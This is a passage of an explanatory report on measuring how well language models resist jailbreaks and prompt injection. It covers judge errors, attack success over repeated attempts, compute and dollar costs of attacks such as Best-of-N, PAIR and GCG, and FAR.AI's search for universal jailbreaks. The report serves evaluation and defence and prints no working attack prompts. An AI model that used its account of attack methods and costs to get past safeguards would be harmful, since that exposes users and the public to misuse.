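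Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data from a different task, marking answers to biology questions. For one judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident but wrong ranking. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

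### Searches that exploit the judge

Many attacks generate many replies and keep the one that the judge rates highest, which may be one the judge wrongly rated as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes will record a false success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each. An error rate measured on single replies therefore understates the error rate of a search that keeps the best of many.

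When the judge's scores also guide the search, the search can move towards replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. The false-alarm rate then rises during the attack, so a correction based on ordinary replies no longer works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that people's ratings of harm stayed largely flat as attacks progressed, which suggests that some of the searches were finding flaws in the judge instead of the model.

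One of the attacks, Best-of-N, randomly changes the characters in a request and samples up to 10,000 replies. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people considered harmful. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for missed successes. In the worked example, it would give 1.8% instead of 2%.

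Evaluators can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the search and another for the final score, though both may make the same mistakes. Having people check the replies scored as successes is safer.

Defences can benefit from the judge's errors too. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the evaluator's judge as a filter and block every reply the judge flags. The defence's measured attack success rate would then be zero by definition, however many harmful replies the judge missed.

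### False refusals and lost usefulness

A model that refuses every request also has an attack success rate of zero, and in this case the judge's labels are correct. Evaluators therefore also need to report how much a defence reduces the system's usefulness to ordinary users. One measure is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. It is most informative when the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as in JailbreakBench. For agents, evaluators can compare the share of ordinary tasks completed with and without the defence.

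These measures need judges too, and it can be unclear whether a reply refuses or helps. Some models that were asked how to steal card data explained how to protect it. When Bin Safi counted such replies as evasions instead of refusals, the share of non-refusals rose by 8.9 percentage points.

A worthwhile defence has to do better than refusing requests at random. Randomly refusing half of all requests halves both the success rate of single attacks and the number of tasks the system completes. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard roughly halved the number of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. It cut the fixed attack's success from 30% to zero, while random refusal that lost as many tasks would have cut it to about 16%. PIGuard reduced the adaptive search's overall success from 100% to 71%. Random refusal would have roughly halved the success of each single attempt, but the two reductions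 are not directly comparable, because a search can try again after a refusal.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false refusal rate can refuse far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. A filter that refuses 1% of harmless requests would refuse about 10,000 of them a day and stop at most 100 attacks.

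## From average success rates to the worst case

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, an attack success rate is an average over many targets, such as harmful requests or simulated inboxes. Real attackers can try repeatedly and concentrate on whichever targets look weak. How much this helps them depends on how the successes are spread across the targets, which the average doesn't show.

### The same average, different risks

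Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt succeeds against target i. If attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. The expected share of targets that fall at least once is therefore

ASR@N = average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Three very different systems can all have an average success rate of 1% on a single attempt:

| How the 1% arises | Share of targets broken within 100 attempts |
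|---|---|
| Every target has a 1% chance | 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% |
| One target in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^100) = 10% |
| One target in a hundred always falls, the rest never | 1% |

If every target has some chance of being broken on each attempt, an attacker can break more of them by trying repeatedly, but if only a tenth of the targets are weak, 100 attempts per target will break nearly all of that tenth and none of the rest.

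The top and bottom rows are the limits. Extra vulnerability is largely wasted on a target that would probably have fallen anyway, so an even spread gives the attacker the most. For an average single-attempt rate m,

m ≤ ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^N

The upper limit applies only to attackers who don't learn between attempts, unlike the successful ones in the contests that Jain and colleagues ran.

Real results fall between the limits. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success against every target, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%.

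A simple mixture fits much better. If 63% of targets had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest had none, the three figures would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. But the data can't show that the remaining 37% are safe. If each of them had a one in 10,000 chance per attempt, they would add less than half a percentage point to the total after 100 attempts, but the total would reach about 86% after 10,000.

### What zero successes can show

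Suppose an attack fails in all 300 trials. The true success probability p could still be above zero, so the tester looks for the largest p that is reasonably compatible with the result. The usual standard, 95% confidence, excludes any p that would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 1%. After n trials without a success, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

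Seeing no successes in 300 trials is weak evidence that a system can withstand a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 300 trials have a 74% chance of producing no successes, yet an attacker would succeed at least once 63% of the time with 1,000 tries and 99% of the time with 5,000. To show that 1,000 tries have less than a 1% chance of producing a success, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a success.

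The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 100 attempts on each of three targets, the tester has seen only three targets withstand attack. With n = 3, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of similar targets that would be compromised within 100 attempts.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack on its browser agent had succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed in at most 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is a strong result for an agent that reads web pages, but many attacks could still succeed if millions of people use it.

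The limit also applies only to the attack the tester ran. When Nasr and colleagues tried static attacks on GPT-5 Mini, zero successes in 80 scenarios would have given an upper limit of 3.7% on the success rate. Their search then succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

### Curves instead of single numbers

For an image classifier, the tester can record the smallest change d(xᵢ) that makes the classifier misclassify each picture. The accuracy at every perturbation budget then follows from one set of measurements:

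accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[d(xᵢ) > ε]

Take two models and four pictures, with the smallest successful changes in units of 1/255:

| | Smallest changes | Accuracy at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 12, 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The models are tied at the standard budget of 8/255. Model B is clearly better against an attacker limited to 4/255, and model A is clearly better against one who can use 10/255.

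A measured curve is an upper bound on a model's robustness, so more searching can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues used this to save computing time. They compared a new candidate after 4,000 queries per picture with an established model after 12,000. The candidate's curve was already lower at every budget, so they concluded that it was less robust and needed no further queries. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the candidate's.

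They also propose ranking models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best real one on each picture. This score doesn't require choosing a budget, but it reduces the curve to an average again. In the example above, model A has an area of 8.75 and model B has 8, so A would rank higher even though tiny changes make it fail on half the pictures. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area hides such differences and advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

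For language models, the equivalent curve plots attack success against the number of attempts, which can distinguish between systems that attackers can all break eventually. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, contestants often broke models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. A test that measured only whether anyone succeeded would have rated both groups of models the same.

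### Best-of-N and the disputed power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by John Hughes and colleagues, introduced the attack mentioned earlier, which keeps altering a request's characters at random until it gets a harmful reply. They reported that success followed a power law in the number of attempts. If this law held, a tester could measure success over a few hundred attempts and predict it for 10,000.

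In a power law, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly c · N^(−ν) with a fixed exponent ν, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same number. This may seem odd, since the chance that a single request survives falls exponentially. The power law comes from mixing easy and hard requests. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken is

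∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

This leaves 10% of requests unsuccessful after nine attempts and 1% after 99, which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. After many attempts, only the hardest requests are left, so the curve's shape depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 requests from AdvBench, and found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of unbroken requests by only about a fifth when the exponent is 0.1, but by 99% when it is 2. A defender who fitted a fixed power law to the early attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after many more.

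Biroli's alternative model draws each request's difficulty from a bell curve, which implies too few almost unbreakable requests to produce a power law. He fitted the model on 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the results for 10,000. For two Qwen models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A model by Feng and colleagues, which implies a power law, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

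Biroli also explains a sudden acceleration that other researchers had reported at large numbers of attempts. When only one request in a test set is still unbroken, the curve depends on that request alone, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially with further attempts. Smaller sets reach this point after fewer attempts. In his data, the acceleration came later as he added requests, which supports his view that it comes from the size of the test set rather than the model. AdvBench's many near-duplicates could make the effect worse because they leave fewer distinct hard requests.

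When people checked samples of the replies without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks that Biroli's main judge had flagged, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's classifier. The success rates in his main results are therefore much too high. Biroli repeated the analysis with HarmBench's labels, and again counting only the replies that both judges had flagged. The exponent still drifted, and the predictions were at least as accurate as in the main analysis.

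Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A smaller test with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The results are good evidence against assuming a fixed exponent, but they don't provide a formula for commercial models, which Biroli didn't test. His model also excludes attackers who use earlier replies to improve their next attempt.

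The experiments also show why an evaluator has to define what counts as an attempt. An attacker can collect one reply to each of 100 altered prompts, or 100 replies to one altered prompt. In Biroli's model, extra replies to the same prompt are about as useful as new prompts at first, but become less useful after roughly two replies for a Llama model and 15 for a Gemma model, by his fitted values.

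### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures would be serious even if they happened once in a million requests, and ordinary testing would probably never produce one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* states the problem as estimating

P(C(M(x))) for x drawn from D

Here M is the model, D is the distribution of inputs it will receive, and C is a detector that recognises a catastrophic output. The usual alternative is to have a red team look for inputs that cause catastrophes, then train the model until those inputs become harmless. This gives no estimate of the risk from inputs the red team didn't find.

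In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such failures. For each request in a small sample, they estimate the probability that the model produces the bad output, even if it never does so in the test. When the output is a specific text, they can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the text's tokens. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to predict the maximum among many more requests.

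The forecast uses the score −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the riskiest requests, this score is assumed to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. In a made-up example, each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves −log p for the worst one:

| Requests | −log p for the worst request | Chance of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
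| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who collected one reply to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure. But the probabilities suggest that a set of 100,000 requests would include one that triggers the failure in about one of every seven replies.

This can give a warning that counting failures can't, but it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the measured data. Biroli's results show how a pattern fitted to small numbers can change at larger ones. The forecast also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the sample. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who searches for bad requests will find them sooner than the forecast predicts.

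### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to find a classifier's weakest points by planting mistakes in its training data. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where canaries are planted examples that reveal how much a model memorises (a later section covers these). Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and the training method of Mądry and colleagues:

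1. Train a reference network on the original 50,000 pictures.
2. For each picture, find the wrong class with the highest score and let m be the correct class's lead over it. Estimate the lead that would remain after the worst allowed change as m − ε·‖∇m‖₁, the same arithmetic as for the linear classifier earlier.
3. Choose the 500 pictures with the lowest estimates and replace their labels with that wrong class, leaving the pictures unchanged. These are the canaries.
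4. Train a new network on the altered data, using the same defence.
5. Keep the canaries that the new network classifies with the planted label. There were 337, or 67.4%.
6. Run 20 steps of PGD on each of these, with a budget of 8/255, to make the network return the original, correct label.

The last step succeeded for 91.1% of the 337, while an ordinary attack on the same network succeeded for only 36.8% of the test pictures the network had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit exposes failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

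But the ordinary attack's percentage counts right answers made wrong, while the audit's counts wrong answers made right, which is seldom what an attacker wants. That change may also be easier to cause, because the planted labels contradict what the network learned from 49,500 other pictures. Robust accuracy already counts a picture as an error if the network gets it wrong without an attack, so reversing that error doesn't add a failure the standard measure missed.

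Jung and Szyller's control experiment helps explain the 91.1%. They matched each canary with an ordinary training picture of the same class and a similar estimated lead, and left that picture's label unchanged. The network misclassified 119 of these 500 pictures as the class the reference network had ranked second. PGD restored the correct label for 118 of the 119, or 99.2%, and needed smaller changes on average than for the canaries. Planting false labels therefore produced many more wrong answers, but wrong answers were easy to reverse even without it.

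When the researchers chose pictures and false labels at random, the network learned only 15 of the 500 false labels, but PGD reversed 12 of those, so the high recovery rate doesn't depend on finding unusually weak pictures. In a separate experiment, they varied how often each canary appeared in the training data. PGD reversed 65.9% of the wrong answers when the canaries were absent, 65.6% when each appeared once and 35.9% when each appeared ten times. So the recovery rate depends partly on how firmly the network has learned the planted mistake.

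This also affects the comparison between defences. MART and TRADES are two other methods of training on attacked pictures:

| Training method | Ordinary attack success | Canaries given the planted label | Share of those reversed | Share of all canaries reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63% |

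As a share of all 500 canaries, the reversals for TRADES and for the method of Mądry and colleagues are nearly equal. Jung and Szyller emphasise the differences in the fourth column, where TRADES looks much stronger, but TRADES also learned almost every planted label.

The audit therefore mostly measures how easily an attacker can undo mistakes, many of which the audit created. It still confirms that some pictures lie very close to a boundary between classes, which an average can hide. A more direct test would take such pictures with their correct labels, keep those the network classifies correctly, and record the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each one.

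### What evaluators and laboratories publish

In January 2025, NIST published work on agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against agents, and recommended measuring attack success over repeated attempts. NIST's AI centre later worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies on a paper about a large public contest.

Attack success rates in contests depend heavily on what is counted. Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a spring 2025 contest, or about 3.4% per attempt. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes results from Gray Swan's contests both as one violation in every 25 chats and as a 100% attack success rate. Both figures can be correct if the 100% refers to whether anyone ever succeeded.

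Few companies publish the curve between those extremes. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta gave no such results. Published figures for recent models include:

| Model and test | Single-attempt or average rate | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
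| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt injection | – | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt injection | – | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect prompt injection | 3.77% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, jailbreaks about chemical weapons | 1.4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon, jailbreaks about chemical weapons | 5.7% | – |

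The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 figure from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The last two rows, from November 2026, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Because the tests differ, only the rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared directly with each other, as can the two on chemical weapons.

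Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting: it resisted every attack while coding, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it was operating a computer. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the attack success rate for computer use from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the improvement is a difference of three scenarios, too few to measure the safeguards' effect precisely.

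A single success rate for a newer model doesn't determine how often attacks would succeed given more attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4% per attempt means that 100 independent attempts on each target could break anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of the targets. For Opus 5, a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts is compatible with anything from 2% to 74% within 1,000.

Even when a test allows repeated attempts, the reported figure may be a per-attempt average. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment but reported successes as a share of all attacks. With improved safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4% in samples of roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, which implies about 31 to 45 successes. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in each environment, there were 22 to 32 environments, and the successes could all have come from one of them or been spread across all of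 them.

Averages also combine attackers of very different skill. In one set of contest results, Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts, but the successful quarter averaged about 133 successes each. The 2.8% therefore understates what the most successful participants can do, and a determined attacker is more like them than like the average participant.

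## Measuring security by what an attack costs

Counting attempts gives every attempt equal weight, but one may take a few seconds with a ready-made template and another may need hours of searching on a rented computer. Security engineers have long measured a system's work factor, the effort or money an attacker needs to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Trying every key would eventually work, so the cipher is secure only because this takes too much work.

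Two systems can have the same attack success rate and very different work factors. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article, where one complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts records a 100% success rate for both. Plotting success against the number of attempts would separate these two models, but it could not compare a template that takes little compute with a gradient search that takes much more.

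### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the floating-point operations that an attack uses, meaning the additions and multiplications a computer performs to run a model. Unlike time or rental cost, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. A model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly this many operations to process L tokens:

operations ≈ 2 · N · L

Working backwards through the model to compute a gradient takes about twice as many operations as running it forwards. The total for one step of an attack includes the operations needed to generate the target's reply, compute any gradients, run any second model that writes the attack, and judge the reply.

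The study compared three attacks. JailBroken disguises the request in one of eight preset ways, chosen at random. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target's last reply. GCG adds a string of 20 tokens to the request and uses gradients to improve that string one token at a time. GCG takes the most compute because each step tries 128 candidate strings on the target.

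Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests and stopped early if it succeeded. For several step limits, the researchers plotted the share of requests broken against the average number of operations used per request. They found the compute needed to reach 50% risk, which is the average number of operations per request at the lowest step limit where the attack broke at least half the requests.

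Suppose each step of an attack takes 3 trillion operations. Out of four requests, the attack succeeds on the first at step 1, on the second at step 2, on the third at step 5, and never on the fourth. With a limit of two steps per request, the first request takes one step and the other three take two each, for a total of seven. The attack succeeds on half the requests, using an average of 7/4 × 3 = 5.25 trillion operations per request.

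The results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, were:

| Attack | Success, 0.5 billion parameters | Success, 7 billion | Operations to 50% risk, 0.5 billion | Operations to 50% risk, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 99% | 94% | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 15.5 trillion | 38.9 trillion |
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20.0 trillion | 399.7 trillion |

PAIR broke the two models almost equally often, but it needed 2.5 times as many operations to break half the requests on the larger one. The larger model didn't necessarily withstand more steps of the attack. A model with 15 times as many parameters needs 15 times as many operations to write the same reply, so attacking it takes more computation even if the attack succeeds after the same number of steps. Running the target accounts for nearly all of GCG's computation, so size alone would explain a 15-fold increase,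 compared with the 20-fold increase measured. An attacker who runs the model has to supply the extra computation, but one who uses a company's hosted model pays the company's price, which may not rise in the same proportion.

Comparing models of the same size avoids this problem. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is available in versions from successive stages of its training. JailBroken needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% risk after the model had trained on example answers, 40.9 trillion after the next stage and 25.7 trillion after the last. The later training therefore roughly halved the computation the attack needed. The three versions rank in the same order by ordinary success rate, which rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%.

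Operation counts are most useful for comparing attacks with one another. A sensible attacker uses the cheapest attack that works, so a test can show only that

work factor ≤ lowest cost among the attacks tried

For the larger Qwen2.5 model, JailBroken requires the least compute, at 22.8 trillion operations. GCG requires much more, but that doesn't protect the model against someone who can use templates. The same reasoning applies to a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. This training raised the compute needed for PAIR from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations, but JailBroken still needed the least, rising only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion. GCG became more effective, succeeding on 67% of requests instead of 36%. Attacks on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment requests, which needed the most, as for cybercrime requests, which needed the least.

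### How far to trust the counts

Ten steps is very few for a gradient search. GCG changes one token per step, so in ten steps it can replace at most half of its 20-token string. A model reported as never reaching 50% risk might have reached it at step 50. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, and the study tested no commercial models with filters around them. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted none of the attacks to a defence. Their count leaves out the human work of inventing an attack.

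The published totals don't fit the formula either. At the input lengths given, one verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 trillion operations (2 × 8 billion × 2,000 tokens), more than the entire 15.5 trillion reported for PAIR on the smaller Qwen2.5 model. If the totals leave out some of the judge's computation, adding it could change the ratios between models as well as the absolute numbers.

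The judge may also have inflated PAIR's success rates, because it saw the rewritten request and not the original goal. In the study's example of a success, the goal was to download pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, PAIR had turned this into a request for a guide to sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe.

The differences between models are also small in practice. Running PAIR on all 200 requests took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics card, or 9 to 18 seconds per request, so an attacker would hardly notice if one model took two or three times as long to break as another.

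### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures, in dollars, the cost of attacking commercial models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one risk area. The five areas were chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Universal jailbreaks matter because harmful projects take many exchanges with a model, so a trick that works once is of limited use, as Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute.

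The recipes combine 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tried 1,000 random ones and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. Running every recipe on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds and dropped the weak recipes early:

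| Round | Requests per risk area | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first round uses few resources but rarely discards a good recipe. If successes are independent, a recipe that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 25% has an 11% chance.

The headline price is the amount spent on the random recipes divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. It came to about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

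### What a single jailbreak would cost

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Appendix B of the report estimates this cost separately. The imagined attacker picks recipes at random, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining recipe on about 103 requests, enough to distinguish a recipe that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost for one model and one risk area is

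cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the price of one request, s is the share of recipes that pass the first screen, V is the number of recipes in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and D is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose a request costs one cent, 10% of recipes pass the screen, and 20 of 1,000 would pass both tests. Each recipe then takes 17.5 requests on average, and the attacker tries about 50 recipes. Before the correction, the cost is 0.01 × 17.5 × 50 = $8.75. Without the screen, it would be about $51.50.

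The correction depends on how many techniques the successful recipes share. If two recipes use five techniques between them and share three, their overlap is 3/5. If they were the only successes and equally likely to pass, D would be 1.6, which raises the estimated cost by 60%. Timm and colleagues reason that many versions of one trick are harder to find than the same number of separate tricks.

That reasoning doesn't seem right for an attacker who picks at random. If 20 of 1,000 recipes work, finding one takes about 50 tries whether or not the 20 resemble each other. Their similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all versions of one trick with a single fix. The corrected figure probably overestimates the attacker's cost somewhat.

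If no recipe works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, the team applies the 3/n limit from the previous section, which sets W to about 3. For a pool of 1,000 recipes, a random search would need to try at least 333 on average, so the lower bound on the cost is about $14,200.

This bound is rough. The report gives the same $14,200 for every model and risk area without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker uses the screen. Under the formula, the cost should vary with the model's price and the screening method, so the figure seems to be a shared cap. It also bounds only the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay far less.

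### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random recipes | Among 500 expert recipes | Spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the last column covers every risk area except biology, where the estimate was over $14,200 for all four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area tested. This contradicts the report, in which the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

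The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. For cyberattacks, the team spent $24 per universal jailbreak found on Grok, but the appendix lists the cost of finding one as $206. When the number of requests in the first screen varies from 1 to 30, Gemini's median cost across the risk areas ranges from $285 to $979 and Grok's from $122 to $323, though Grok's is always lower. The estimates also use each company's prices, so a price cut would make a model look less secure even if its safeguards stayed the same.

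### Why these figures are a minimum standard

The leaderboard excludes adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target model's replies. Each recipe is fixed in advance, including any follow-up message. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches because running them for so many recipes and requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that such searches can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show how well either model would resist an adaptive attack.

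FAR.AI therefore calls its criterion a Minimal Standard. A model meets it if its safeguards stop every known or easily found recipe of this kind from reliably getting dangerous help. Other companies already use defences that stop these recipes, so a developer whose model fails could have prevented the weakness. A pass is much less informative than a failure, and the announcement itself calls the leaderboard "a floor".

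Other testers have broken GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that did well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard report. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and OpenAI then blocked the specific attacks.

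According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures the defender's effort, but not how much effort an attack would require.

FAR.AI's recipes also produced no universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the UK institute had developed one for cyberattacks in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't directly conflict. But six hours of expert work would cost $1,200 at an assumed $200 an hour, which is less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for models on which it found no universal jailbreak.

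Expert time may be a better unit for attacks that depend on skill. Davies reports that the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart, though testers eventually broke every system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models.

### Cheaper tools and shared discoveries

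A work factor measured today may not last, because attackers' tools improve. The red-teamer's recipes were universal about 12 times as often as random ones for Grok, and about 26 times as often for Gemini. Once someone has written down which techniques work, a beginner can start from that list. The *Claudini* experiments showed that AI agents can already develop better attack algorithms. FAR.AI's prices exclude the cost of developing the attack toolkit, so they understate what an attacker starting from scratch would spend, although copying a finished toolkit costs almost nothing.

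Many attackers can also use the same jailbreak. FAR.AI's evaluation *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so attackers could use it without paying to find a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that people who find jailbreaks may sell or publish them, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If 10,000 people split the cost of a jailbreak that took $14,200 to find, each would pay $1.42.

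By the standards of cryptography, none of these systems is secure. Renting 100 graphics cards for a day at $2 an hour each costs $4,800, which many criminals could afford. A cipher's designer can double the work of trying every key by adding one bit to the key, with almost no effect on users. Language models have no such setting, and stronger safeguards often get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but can inconvenience harmless users.

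### Cost against gain

Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness. Making attacks too expensive for realistic attackers may protect a system as well as making them fail more often. Let F be the cost of finding a jailbreak, g the gain from each use, u the cost of each use, and n the number of uses before the developer blocks it. An attacker who wants money will profit only if

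n × (g − u) > F

If each use brings in $1 after costs, a jailbreak that cost $58 to find pays for itself after 58 uses, and one that cost $14,200 needs 14,200 uses. The developer can therefore deter attackers who want a profit by making jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them sooner. Faster blocking also limits the damage when a jailbreak is shared, because it reduces the total number of times people can use it.

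This argument is convincing for spam and fraud, where attackers want a profit. It is much weaker for mass-casualty weapons, since a cost of $14,200 is unlikely to deter a group willing to kill thousands of people. Attackers can also switch models. If Grok can give the help they need, the low cost of attacking it matters more than the high cost of attacking Claude Fable 5. The higher cost becomes more important if only Claude Fable 5 is capable enough.

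The dollar estimates also leave out the risk of getting caught. A search like FAR.AI's sends thousands of requests, many of which the model refuses. A company that watches for this pattern could close the account before the search succeeds. Including that risk would raise the work factor for hosted models, but not for models that attackers can download and run themselves.

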